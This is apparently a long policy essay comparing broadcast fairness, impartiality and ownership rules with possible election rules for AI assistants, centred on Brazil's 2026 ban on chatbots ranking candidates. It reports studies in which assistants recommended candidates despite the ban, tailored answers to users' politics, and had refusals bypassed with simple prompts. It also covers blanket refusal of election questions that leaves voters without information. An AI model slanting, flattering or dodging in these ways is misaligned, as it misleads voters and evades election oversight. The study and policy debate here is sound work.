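Section 315 of the Communications Act is narrower than the fairness doctrine was, and it is still in force. If a station lets a legally qualified candidate use its airtime, it must offer every rival for the same office an equal opportunity, and it may not censor what a candidate says. This "equal time" rule requires comparable time and placement (FCC, 2026), so a slot at four in the morning would not match one in prime time. Stations record free appearances in an online file, where rivals can find them and request their own.

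The equal time rule can work smoothly. When Kamala Harris appeared on *Saturday Night Live* just before the 2024 election, NBC gave Donald Trump time as well (Terry and Ugland, *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*, 2026).

In 1959 Congress exempted genuine newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental, and live coverage of news events. To decide whether an interview programme qualifies, the FCC considers whether it is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether its guests and content are chosen for newsworthiness or for partisan purposes. The FCC exempted ABC's daytime show *The View* in 2002 and Jay Leno's late-night interviews in 2006. Terry and Ugland describe this as a long-established broad reading of the exemption.

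On 21 January 2026 the FCC announced a narrower reading. It said it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify, and that earlier rulings covered only the programmes that had requested them. It then began investigating *The View*. ABC replied that the 2002 decision had settled the matter (Noveck 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*).

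The FCC had some reason to act, because a talk show that invited only one party's candidates would give them free publicity that their opponents lacked, which Congress wanted to prevent. The conservative Media Research Center counted 31 Democrats and no Republican elected officials on late-night shows in the second half of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions*. However, the rule covers only candidates, and many politicians who appear on these shows are not running for office at the time.

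Critics object to the choice of targets. The notice addressed television, but the same reasoning would seem to apply to radio, as the law firm Wiley noted in *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026). Many radio hosts are conservative. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, accused the administration of wanting to silence its critics.

The immediate effect was fewer candidates on television. Tani (2026) found in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that the show had cut its candidate bookings since February. ABC also released Jimmy Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, on YouTube instead of broadcasting it, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026).

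In April the FCC began an early review of the licences of all eight stations that ABC owns. It had not used this power for more than half a century, as Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) reports. The official reason was possible discrimination in the diversity programmes of ABC's parent company, Disney. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review as probable retaliation for speech. She counted eleven calls by Trump in two years to take away ABC's licences, and found that the review alone posed "a risk sufficient to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". As in Anthropic's California case, the judge relied heavily on officials' public statements.

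Section 315 does not apply to cable channels or AI, and it would be hard to adapt. A candidate's appearance triggers it, and an assistant's summary of a candidate is not an appearance. Requiring equal word counts would not help, because an assistant could spend 200 words on one candidate's achievements and 200 on another's scandals. Requiring equal numbers of answers would not work either, since far more people may ask about a president than about an unknown challenger. A more workable version would let each candidate write a short statement and require the assistant to show all of them beside any answer about that contest. Voters would then see text the operator could not edit, although the answer could still be slanted.

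### Due impartiality in Britain

British law has required impartiality from commercial television since the 1950s. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, now enforces it through a code. News must be duly accurate and duly impartial. Other programmes must be impartial about political controversies, either within one programme or across a linked series. On major controversies they must include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the programme, so Ofcom does not judge impartiality by counting minutes. Presenters may give their own opinions if opposing views get a proper hearing.

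Ofcom acts after a broadcast, which it can replay because licensees must keep recordings. It can order a station to broadcast Ofcom's findings, fine the station or revoke its licence. In 2019 it fined the Russian state channel RT £200,000 for seven breaches in programmes about subjects such as the war in Syria and the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal. RT challenged the decision in court and lost.

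Recent cases have mostly concerned GB News, a channel launched in 2021 with many right-leaning presenters. In February 2024 it broadcast an hour in which voters questioned the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Ofcom decided that Sunak had been able to promote his government largely unchallenged in an election year, and fined the channel £100,000. GB News called this an attack on free speech and challenged it in court.

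The High Court ruled for GB News in a separate case in February 2025. Ofcom had found that Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, broke a ban on politicians acting as newsreaders when he reported breaking news on his evening show. The judge held that the ban applied only to news programmes, that Rees-Mogg's was a current affairs programme, and that a programme could not be both. Ofcom then proposed extending the ban to news in any kind of programme. An AI assistant would constantly raise the same problem of separating news from current affairs, because one answer can report a vote, explain its background and assess the minister responsible.

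It is hard to tell how much the duty has improved British news. Commercial television has always operated under it, so there is no earlier period to compare, as there is with American radio. The code leaves room for a channel with an obvious point of view, such as GB News, and a court can correct the regulator, as Ofcom's defeat showed.

To apply due impartiality to an assistant, a regulator would need a record of the assistant's answers. Because those answers are private, the regulator would have to test the assistant or make the operator keep samples of real conversations, which could expose people's political opinions to the state.

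The regulator would also have to decide what "across a series" means when every user gets a different series. If an assistant praises the government to its supporters and criticises it to its opponents, its answers are balanced on average, but no user has received a balanced account. The duty would therefore have to apply to what each person reads, and the regulator would still have to settle the dispute over what neutrality means.

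### Limits on owners and audiences

Regulators can enforce ownership rules without judging content. In 2004 Congress limited the television stations of any one owner to reaching 39 percent of American households. The FCC checks this when stations change owners. A household counts as reached if it could receive a station, whether or not anyone there watches it.

Germany limits television ownership by share of viewing. Its constitutional court has held that lawmakers must prevent any one owner from gaining dominant power over public opinion, and must act early because such power is hard to undo. Under a treaty between the German states, a company is presumed to have this power if its channels attract 30 percent of annual television viewing, or 25 percent if it is also dominant in a related media market. A company above the limit may not acquire more channels and must sell some, shrink its market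 position or open its airtime to others.

The best-known use of these rules came in January 2006, when a German commission on media concentration opposed the purchase of the television group ProSiebenSat.1 by Axel Springer, publisher of the tabloid *Bild*. ProSiebenSat.1 had about 22 percent of television viewing. The commission counted Springer's newspaper readership as the equivalent of another 17 percent, added smaller amounts for magazines and other media, and reached a total of more than 42 percent. The cartel office also prohibited the deal, and Springer abandoned it. In 2014 the highest administrative court held that the media regulators had acted unlawfully. The commission had made a serious attempt to add up influence across media, but it had chosen the weights itself.

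Neither country's limit would restrict a dominant assistant. Anyone with a phone can reach any major chatbot, so a limit on potential reach would treat ChatGPT and its smallest rival alike. The American rule also applies mainly to purchases, and an assistant can become dominant just by attracting users. The German limit starts from television, so a company without a channel has a share of zero. An effective limit would have to measure attention across all news sources, as Prat does. The percentage would matter a great deal, because by Prat's worst-case formula an owner with 30 percent of the nation's attention could overturn a lead of 43 points.

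A lesser-known German rule may be more useful. It requires a private channel with 10 percent of viewing to give some of its weekly airtime to independent producers, whose programmes it may not edit. Under this rule RTL, one of the largest private channels, carried programmes from a company founded by the film-maker Alexander Kluge. A similar rule could require an assistant above a certain market share to let an independent organisation answer some political questions inside the same app, using its own system prompt and choice of sources. Users would get a second opinion without looking for it, but someone would have to choose the organisation, and a government could choose one friendly to it.

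### German rules for services that select the news

Since November 2020 the German treaty has also covered media intermediaries, which are services such as search engines and social networks that collect, select and present other people's journalism. Intermediaries with more than a million monthly users in Germany must publish, in understandable language, the main criteria by which they select and rank content, the weight of each, and how their algorithms work. They must also promptly disclose changes to these criteria.

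The treaty also forbids intermediaries that strongly influence the visibility of journalism from discriminating against particular outlets. An intermediary breaks this rule if it systematically departs from its published criteria without good reason, or if the criteria themselves unfairly obstruct an outlet. The outlet usually has to complain to a state media authority, which can fine the intermediary up to €500,000.

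An early case began in November 2020, when Google started showing text from the federal health ministry's website in prominent boxes when people searched for illnesses. NetDoktor, a commercial health site, went to court, and in February 2021 judges in Munich provisionally stopped the arrangement under competition law. The media authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein had opened its own case under the discrimination rule. Even if the ministry's advice was good, a dominant search engine had put the government's text above everyone else's.

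The treaty fits AI answers only in part. It defines an intermediary as a service that does not combine other people's journalism into an offering of its own, and an operator could argue that a chatbot falls outside this definition because it combines its sources into a single text. Even if a court disagreed, the rules would protect news outlets when the chatbot retrieves sources but do little for a political party that the system prompt disfavours. When German media associations and campaign groups complained about Google's AI summaries in September 2025, they did so under the EU's Digital Services Act instead.

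### Whether one dominant assistant revives the scarcity argument

In *Red Lion* (1969), the Supreme Court allowed the FCC to impose rules on broadcasters that it could not have imposed on other media. Far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to license some and exclude the rest. The court concluded that the government could require licensees to share the frequencies, and that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters. It added that it would reconsider if the rules reduced coverage of controversial subjects.

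In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the court refused to allow a similar rule for newspapers. Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, had used a state law to demand that the *Herald* print his replies to editorials criticizing him. His side argued that newspapers had become so concentrated that ordinary people could no longer answer them. The court took this seriously but held unanimously that the government may not tell editors what to print. It also warned that editors might steer clear of controversy to avoid having to publish replies.

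A dominant AI company resembles the *Herald* more than the Red Lion station. Its position comes from money, computing power and users' habits, and nobody needs a government licence to compete with it. In 1997 the court declined to extend the scarcity argument to the internet. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court has repeatedly upheld the argument for broadcasting, and that concentrated ownership may make the court reluctant to abandon it. But keeping the argument for broadcasting would preserve rules for television without extending them to anyone else.

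*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) makes a fairness duty for platforms look even less likely. Florida and Texas had restricted how social media companies could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed is expression, and that a state may not override it to get a better balance of views. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. Justice Samuel Alito called the passage on feeds non-binding.

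The Supreme Court has not decided whether an AI's answers count as its operator's speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company leaves moderation to a language model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. An operator that deliberately writes a political slant into its prompt would have a strong claim to be expressing a view, stronger than that of an operator whose assistant leans left by accident. American law could therefore protect deliberate slant more than accidental slant.

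Cable television may offer a better legal argument for regulating one dominant assistant. In its two *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* rulings in the 1990s, the Supreme Court rejected the scarcity argument for cable but recognised that a cable company controls which channels reach a subscriber's home. It upheld a law that made cable companies carry local stations, because the law applied regardless of what those stations said. An assistant through which most people reach the news has similar control. A rule that made it carry links to all qualifying news outlets, or let rival services into its app, would have a better chance in court than a rule that required balanced answers.

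European courts give governments more room to regulate broadcasters. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a regulator could revoke a television channel's licence for repeatedly breaking impartiality rules. The channel had supported the Communist Party, then in opposition, and argued that the authorities had closed it for political reasons. The judges did not find enough evidence of that.

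## Rules for platforms and chatbots during elections

In March 2026 Brazil's electoral court told AI companies in advance which political answers their assistants may not give, a harder task than judging programmes after they air, as broadcasting regulators do. Researchers and journalists then tested the assistants repeatedly before the general election, which had its first round on 4 October and any runoffs set for 25 October. Brazilians were also early to adopt ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil is preparing for its first real AI election* cites a 2025 OpenAI report that ranks the country among the top three for weekly use.

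### Brazil's ban on ranking candidates

In Brazil, judges both run the elections and settle disputes about them. Reformers created this system in 1932 because they thought legislators had too direct an interest in the results. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE in Portuguese) has seven members, and none serves for more than four years. Three come from the Supreme Court, two from another high court, and two are lawyers whom the president picks from lists. Fernando Neisser, an election lawyer quoted in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, says the electoral courts can take down content in an hour or two, while an ordinary court might take a month.

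Resolution 23.755/2026 forbids companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns or parties. Their systems also may not give political opinions, state a preference, or directly or indirectly favour or disfavour anyone in the election. The ban applies even when the user asks for advice. The recommendation that Mia Taylor in Los Angeles had to press Claude for would have broken the ban.

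AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that the resolution names no specific penalty. Diogo Rais, a specialist in electoral law, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine, but the amounts are not set in advance and a company could challenge them. Neisser explains that the court can fill in the details of existing election law but cannot invent a new penalty. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, thinks that even regulating AI in campaigns is "largely uncharted territory", because no statute deals with it clearly.

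Brazilian courts can suspend a platform nationwide, as a Supreme Court justice did with X in August 2024 after the company defied court orders and closed its Brazilian office. X came back in October only after it had complied and paid its fines. A court could also threaten an AI company with suspension, but if millions of people used its assistant for school and work, suspending it shortly before a vote would hurt them too.

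João Victor Archegas, a researcher at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), told Courthouse News that companies might have to make structural changes to their systems, since building a separate version of a model for one election would be difficult. That seems too pessimistic, because an operator can add a sentence to the system prompt for Brazilian users, or switch on an output filter, without retraining the model. His other worry, that foreign companies are hard to compel, is more serious. In March the court had no working relationship with OpenAI like the one it had built with social media companies since 2018, and Neisser did not expect one in time for the election.

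### Compliance plans

To make the ban easier to check, the court issued an ordinance on 27 July requiring every service with more than five million monthly users in Brazil to file a compliance plan by 16 August (TSE, 2026). An AI company has to describe the safeguards that stop its assistant from favouring candidates, how it blocks attempts to get round them, and how often it tests them before and during the campaign. The court can order a technical audit, so it does not have to rely on the company's own account.

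The plans are partly public, but the results of the safeguard tests stay confidential, so voters and rival parties cannot see how often an assistant failed. A company can also withhold information from the court by citing a trade secret, a foreign law or a technical obstacle. If the court's president rejects the reason, the court publicly records the refusal as partial non-compliance.

A company that files nothing by the deadline gets five working days to do so. In the meantime, the court lists it as a defaulter on its website and can demand the missing information, allowing at least ten working days for an answer. The company also cannot register to sell promoted election content. This would have little effect on OpenAI, which already bars political advertising from ChatGPT for the 2026 cycle. The filing deadline was only seven weeks before the first round, so a company could spend much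 of the campaign exchanging letters with the court.

### Seven assistants before and after the ban

In April, some weeks after the court published the rule, AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates were, and all three ranked politicians. ChatGPT named Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, who had ruled out running, and Romeu Zema, a former governor of Minas Gerais, as the "technically" best options. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva came between second and fifth. His main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, came last or did not appear. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. Google replied that Gemini responds to the user's prompt and that its answers do not necessarily reflect the company's views. Google's reply is no defence, because the rule applies whatever the user asks.

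ITS Rio measured how common such answers were in two 2026 studies. *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?* covers March, just before the ban, and *Boca de IA* covers May, about two months after it. The researchers opened a new free account with each of seven services and asked each question in a new conversation. They asked whom to vote for, who would be the best president for health, crime or the economy, and who would be the best governor of each of five states. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reports a later round, from 2 to 6 July, which extended the questions about governors to the whole country.

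| Assistant | Answers that ranked candidates, March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0 percent | 100 percent | 97 percent |
| ChatGPT | 82 percent | 91 percent | 94 percent |
| Gemini | 91 percent | 91 percent | 82 percent |
| Perplexity | 100 percent | 91 percent | 76 percent |
| Grok | 100 percent | 82 percent | 100 percent |
| Claude | 17 percent | 55 percent | 100 percent |
| DeepSeek | 73 percent | 36 percent | 85 percent |
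| Average | 66 percent | 78 percent | 90 percent |

The average rose between March and May despite a ban that should have lowered it, but Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. The average for the other six products fell slightly, from 77 to 74 percent. In March Meta AI blocked political questions. In early April Meta replaced the assistant's Llama models with a new line called Muse, and by May it was ranking candidates every time, sometimes with a section on what people were posting on Instagram and Facebook. ITS Rio suspects that the new model caused the change. If that is right, an ordinary product update removed Meta's election safeguard just as the law began to require one.

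The samples are small. The May percentages are consistent with asking each assistant 11 questions once, so a single answer moves a score by nine points. Between March and May, Claude's score rose and DeepSeek's fell by about four answers each, and some of that change could be chance.

ITS Rio also defined ranking broadly. Its researchers found the resolution's four verbs unclear, and no court had yet interpreted them, so they counted any ordering of candidates, for any reason. In July they also counted answers that presented one name as the favourite, gave one candidate more prominence, or mentioned only a few candidates without explaining the choice. When asked for the best candidate, Claude always declined to give an opinion and then described the main contenders one after another. ITS Rio classified all of these answers as rankings, though many voters would call them fair summaries.

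Other answers would break the rule on almost any reading. In May, Grok's reply to a question about crime included a "practical recommendation" to regard Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best record of reducing violence in a state. Perplexity called Tarcísio the strongest name for governor of São Paulo and cited odds from Polymarket, a foreign betting site, although Brazil had banned such election betting in April. The assistants also seldom mentioned presidential candidates from very small parties, which gives the other candidates priority without openly ranking anyone.

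Assistants did get better at pointing users to official sources, such as the electoral court's website. The share of answers that did so rose from 12 percent in March to about 30 percent in May. Gemini's share rose from 8 to 58 percent. It usually ended these answers with advice to consult the court, but it still ranked candidates in them.

### What later tests added

All of ITS Rio's accounts were new, so its results cannot show what an assistant tells someone whose politics it knows. Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, describes a test of this by the campaign group Ekō. Ekō invented three voters, one right-wing, one progressive and one with no stated views. Between 24 June and 1 July it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI the same 25 questions. In some cases the answers changed with the voter's politics, and some recommended candidates.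 The tendency extends beyond Brazilian politics and these four products. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas found it in all 21 models they examined.

Ekō also checked the answers against election law, court decisions and news reports. Meta AI got 24 percent partly or wholly wrong, ChatGPT and Grok 12 percent each, and Gemini 8 percent. The errors included wrong deadlines and mistakes about the rights of voters and candidates. With 25 questions, the gap between the worst assistant and the best may be only four questions, but a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, whatever their politics.

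Jair Bolsonaro attacked Brazil's electronic voting machines for years, and the court barred him from office for spreading false information about the electoral system. AI assistants may have sustained some of the doubts he raised. *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* (Mori, 2026) reports a September study by the research centre InternetLab that found AI tools had reinforced distrust of the system. The ban on ranking candidates does not cover this, because an answer can question the machines without mentioning a candidate. The court would have to rely on its separate rules against plainly false claims about elections, but an assistant can raise doubts without making any false claim.

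*Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026), published on 23 September, reported on an analysis of 18,360 answers from six AI tools, a far larger sample than ITS Rio's. The analysis concluded that the tools do suggest candidates. *IAs evitam indicar voto, mas Lula aparece antes de Flávio Bolsonaro* (Caparroz, 2026), published on 2 October, two days before the first round, described a survey by FGV, a Brazilian university and research institute. FGV found that the assistants avoided recommending a vote, but named Lula first in 98.7 percent of the answers that named both leading candidates.

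Caparroz stresses that this is not a sign of political preference. Lula was the sitting president, and he led Flávio Bolsonaro by 39 percent to 30 in a poll that Terra cited in August. An assistant that sorted candidates by office or polling would list him first. The order may still have mattered, since experiments with search engines found that favourable rankings can sway undecided voters. A voter who consulted several assistants would have found almost the same order in all of them.

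### A clean bill of health, and prosecutors' questions

On 2 September the court's unit for countering disinformation told electoral prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when people asked them to suggest candidates. According to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026), this assessment was generous, because a study of eight chatbots found that they usually declined to endorse anyone but could be prompted into doing so.

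The unit and ITS Rio may have judged similar answers by different standards. Most of the assistants complied if the rule lets them decline to choose and then give an even overview, but nearly all of them broke it if any ordering is forbidden. The court, which wrote the rule, could have published examples of permitted and forbidden answers. Without them, a cautious company has to guess what is allowed, and it is safest refusing everything.

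Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026) reported on 5 September that prosecutors were investigating the large technology companies and had asked the electoral court about its meetings with AI platforms. Federal prosecutors also placed ITS Rio's May results in a case file. Their interest in the meetings was reasonable. A court that privately discusses chatbots' political answers with the companies may be protecting voters, but a court under a government's influence could use the same meetings to pass on that government's wishes.

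Neither Lula's side nor Jair Bolsonaro's is likely to control Brazil's rule for long. Cármen Lúcia, whom Lula appointed to the Supreme Court, led the electoral court when it issued the ban. By July its president was Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Bolsonaro had appointed. However, on 3 August the electoral court announced an agreement with the Attorney General's Office on good practice for AI in the election (TSE, 2026). That office represents the federal government, whose head, Lula, was a candidate.

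A coalition of Brazilian groups found significant gaps in the voluntary election policies of social networks, messaging apps and five AI tools, particularly as generative AI spreads, according to Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says*. The coalition's report was signed by 66 organisations.

The court also offers its own assistant, ChatVote. Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026) reported on 23 October, two days before the runoffs, that regional courts could add it to their websites. ChatVote answers questions about polling places, the electoral calendar and how to justify not voting. A public assistant suits these questions because they have official answers. It would be a poor source of information about candidates, because the state would then be describing its own critics.

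### Europe's guidelines and Romania's annulled election

In March 2024 the European Commission published election guidelines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. They apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission recommends that the companies running these services set up election teams with local knowledge, direct people to official information, agree with national authorities on how to handle emergencies, and review their work after the vote. Services that use generative AI should also draw on reliable sources such as electoral authorities, show those sources where possible, warn users about errors, and test for election-related failures beforehand. The EU has not specified what assistants may say about candidates.

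The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignores them may have to show that its own measures work equally well. This flexibility lets an assistant give useful answers, such as comparing two party programmes, without breaking the rules. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to prove that a company has failed. Anyone can check whether a chatbot recommended a candidate, but only the Commission and the company know whether a risk assessment was adequate. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company, and no national election has yet taken place while ChatGPT was subject to them.

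Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how badly an election can go when the authorities recognise a problem only after people have voted. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had mostly polled in single digits, won the first round with about 23 percent. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, with payments to influencers and some 25,000 accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad had already started voting in the runoff, the court annulled the whole election.

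The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok that month over how it had handled election risks. Romanian authorities barred Georgescu from running in the new election, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won it in May 2025. The evidence for the annulment remains disputed. Romanian journalists reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone.

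The same dispute would be harder to settle if it involved a dominant assistant. TikTok videos are public, so outsiders could count the accounts and watch the posts. An assistant's answers are private, so a court would depend on whatever prompts, model versions and sample answers the operator had kept. A losing candidate could claim that the assistant had been turned against them, and an honest operator might be unable to disprove it. A court could then uphold a manipulated result or throw out a fair one.

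### Restrictions that companies set for themselves

Google started restricting Gemini's answers about elections in early 2024, first in India, and sent users to Google Search instead. Meta AI also blocked election questions during India's vote that year. OpenAI reported after the 2024 American election that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before polling day. OpenAI said ChatGPT had also directed people to an official information site when they asked how to vote, and to the Associated Press and Reuters when they asked for results.

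These restrictions treat every candidate alike, and nobody in government has to draft or enforce them, but they are unreliable. Gemini refused every question in the Brookings quizzes, but it ranked Brazilian candidates in nine out of ten answers in March and May. The quizzes asked for opinions on policy, while ITS Rio asked about candidates, so Google may have set different rules for the two topics, or its restrictions may just have worked better on one than the other. Meta dropped its block in Brazil when it changed models. In the American midterm tests, simple prompts got past Grok's and ChatGPT's refusals.

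A company may also prefer silence because it costs less. In autumn 2025 Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU when a new transparency law for such ads took effect, saying that the rules were unworkable. An AI company could similarly stop its assistant from answering political questions. Voters would lose little if they had several assistants to choose from, but if most of the country relied on one, a private company would have decided how much people could find out about the candidates.

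### Should a chatbot help people choose?

Dutch voters have had voting advice tools for decades. In StemWijzer, the best known, a user responds to about 30 statements, and the program compares the responses with positions the parties have supplied. Anyone can check the calculation, and a party that thinks it has been misrepresented can identify the entry it disputes. A chatbot instead bases its advice on training text and what it finds online, and it cannot reliably explain how it reached a result.

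Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots profiles that matched the positions of particular parties. In 56 percent of cases, the chatbots ranked either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. Some parties hardly ever came first, even when the profile matched them exactly. This is probably because the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA get a lot of coverage and sit near the ends of the political spectrum, where models can easily place people. The authority advised people not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked the companies to prevent it. Centre parties could lose votes because of this slant even if nobody intended it.

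Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) applied a similar test to Hungary's spring 2026 election. Its researchers wrote sets of beliefs to match each party and asked ChatGPT and Gemini for voting advice or percentage matches. In these preliminary results, neither chatbot was reliable. The method has an advantage over political quizzes because it has a right answer. If a voter's positions all match one party's, the chatbot should recommend that party, whatever the tester's own politics.

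Theo Araujo, a Dutch election scholar whose research AFP quotes, worries that voters see chatbots as neutral and so examine their answers less critically. Erikson argues that chatbot advice could help some voters and harm others, and that governments should regulate it with both effects in mind. The EU's AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the maker of a general assistant can argue that it never intended its product for that.

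In Britain the debate has focused on accuracy. The think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion app Replika on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election. Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* concludes that the services are unreliable during elections and asks the government to close the regulatory gap. The test was short, but few Britons yet ask chatbots whom to vote for, so wrong facts are probably a more common danger than voting advice for now.

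American law leaves little room for a ban like Brazil's, because the First Amendment may protect an assistant's answers as its operator's speech, so discussion before the 2026 midterms was mostly about errors. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* points out that the answer to a question about criminal charges against a candidate depends on which version of a news report the assistant retrieves, and a rewritten version may leave out a disputed clause. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies online extremism and disinformation, ran a larger test for such failures. It sent six assistants 400 prompts each about voting in individual states, including false or disputed claims that a voter might repeat, and compared answers in English and Spanish.

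### Refusal or balanced help

A rule that an assistant may never recommend a candidate is easy for outsiders to check. A single recommendation breaks it, and nobody has to decide whether the reasons were fair. The rule also takes away an operator's most direct way of steering votes, since people seem easier to sway on a subject they have asked about.

But refusal also deprives people of help they need. Someone with two jobs and a ballot of thirty names has little time to read party programmes. In a British experiment, talking to an AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Voters the assistant turns away may not read a newspaper instead, and may vote by name recognition, which favours incumbents. Brazil's wording could also lead a nervous company to block factual questions about whether a governor took bribes, because a true answer might disfavour the governor.

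A better rule would separate advice from information. An assistant could tell people what each candidate proposes, what offices they have held and what courts have found against them, but not which candidate is best. It would have to take its list of candidates from the official register and shuffle the order for each user. Regulators could test the shuffling without knowing how the system works. In 400 answers that name Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, each should come first in roughly 45 to 55 percent. If one came first in 98.7 percent, the assistant would fail the test, and regulators would not need to establish a motive.

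The assistant would still need editorial judgement under this rule. It would have to choose which facts to include, and a list that gives equal space to a president and a candidate with 0.1 percent support is misleading. Users could compare these choices in a country with many assistants, but where one dominates, unedited statements from the candidates would at least give them something to compare its summaries with. Voting advice would be safer in a separate tool like StemWijzer, which the assistant could link to.

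### Freezing the system before a vote

Election rules could prohibit changes to a dominant assistant for, say, the last 30 days before polling day, to stop its operator from slanting answers just before the vote. Brazil already freezes the software in its voting machines. Parties and universities can inspect it, and the electoral court then signs and seals it before the election. A freeze would also help auditors, who could ask the same questions every day knowing that any shift in the answers came from chance or new sources.

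A complete freeze would preserve errors as well. In March, ITS Rio's researchers got an answer from Perplexity that Brazil would hold no presidential election in 2026. Voters would be worse off if a company found such a mistake a week before polling day and had to wait to fix it. Companies also need to make changes when candidates withdraw or die, courts move deadlines, or people find new ways to make a chatbot produce fake instructions. A freeze would also lock in any slant that an operator had introduced the day before it began.

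Brazil's ordinance relies on notification instead. A company must report changes that materially affect its safeguards within 48 hours, but routine changes, tests and minor edits are exempt, and the company initially decides which changes are routine. The deadline is also too long, because a company could slant its answers on the Friday before a Sunday vote and not report it until Sunday. The edit could even be reversed before the report was due, since xAI took less than 48 hours to reverse the one that made Grok talk about "white genocide".

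The operator could freeze the model's weights, the system prompt's instructions on politics and the rules for ranking sources, while still letting the assistant find new articles through search. The freeze would include source rules because Grok's preference for Republicans in the midterm tests seems to have come mainly from what it found online. For urgent corrections, the operator could publish the old and new wording as the change goes live, with the name of the person who approved it. Requiring the electoral authority's permission for each correction would be riskier, because it would give officials a say over individual political answers in the weeks when the government has most to gain from influencing them.

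## What regulators and researchers may inspect

A freeze before polling day does little good unless someone outside the company can check that nothing changed. The European Union has the strongest law for this, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Commission enforces against the largest online services. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun giving outside evaluators access by contract.

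### What the Digital Services Act opens up

Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess every year the risks that their services and "related systems" create, including risks to elections, public debate, media pluralism and free expression. They must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The text published by the Council of the EU requires companies to consider "intentional manipulation of their service". That phrase could cover an owner who slants an assistant, but the examples given with it, inauthentic use and automated exploitation, suggest manipulation by outsiders. Each company also carries out its own assessment, so it is unlikely to list its owner as a risk.

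Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they have identified, mostly through measures they choose themselves. An AI company could, for example, require two people to approve edits to the system prompt. But because companies assess their own risks, a risk they miss may get no safeguard.

Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks compliance at least once a year. The company pays for the audit and must answer the auditor's questions and give it access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the company has a month to set out how it will fix the problems, or why it won't. A firm cannot be the auditor if it sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous year.

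Article 39 requires companies to keep a public, searchable record of each advert for a year after it last appears, showing its content, who paid for it, which groups it targeted and how many people it reached. OpenAI started showing adverts in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026, so it will need to keep such a record. The record might reveal a party that bought adverts under another name, but it would not include a slant in ChatGPT's answers, because that is not a paid advert.

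Article 40 gives three groups access to data, on different terms. The Commission and the national regulator where the company is based can demand whatever data they need to check compliance, and can make the company explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Academic researchers can apply to the national regulator for "vetted" status, which obliges the company to give them data for a specific project on systemic risks. They must disclose their funding, be independent of commercial interests and promise to publish their results free of charge. Other researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can ask for data that is already public on the service. That includes millions of posts on X, but very little from ChatGPT, because its answers are private.

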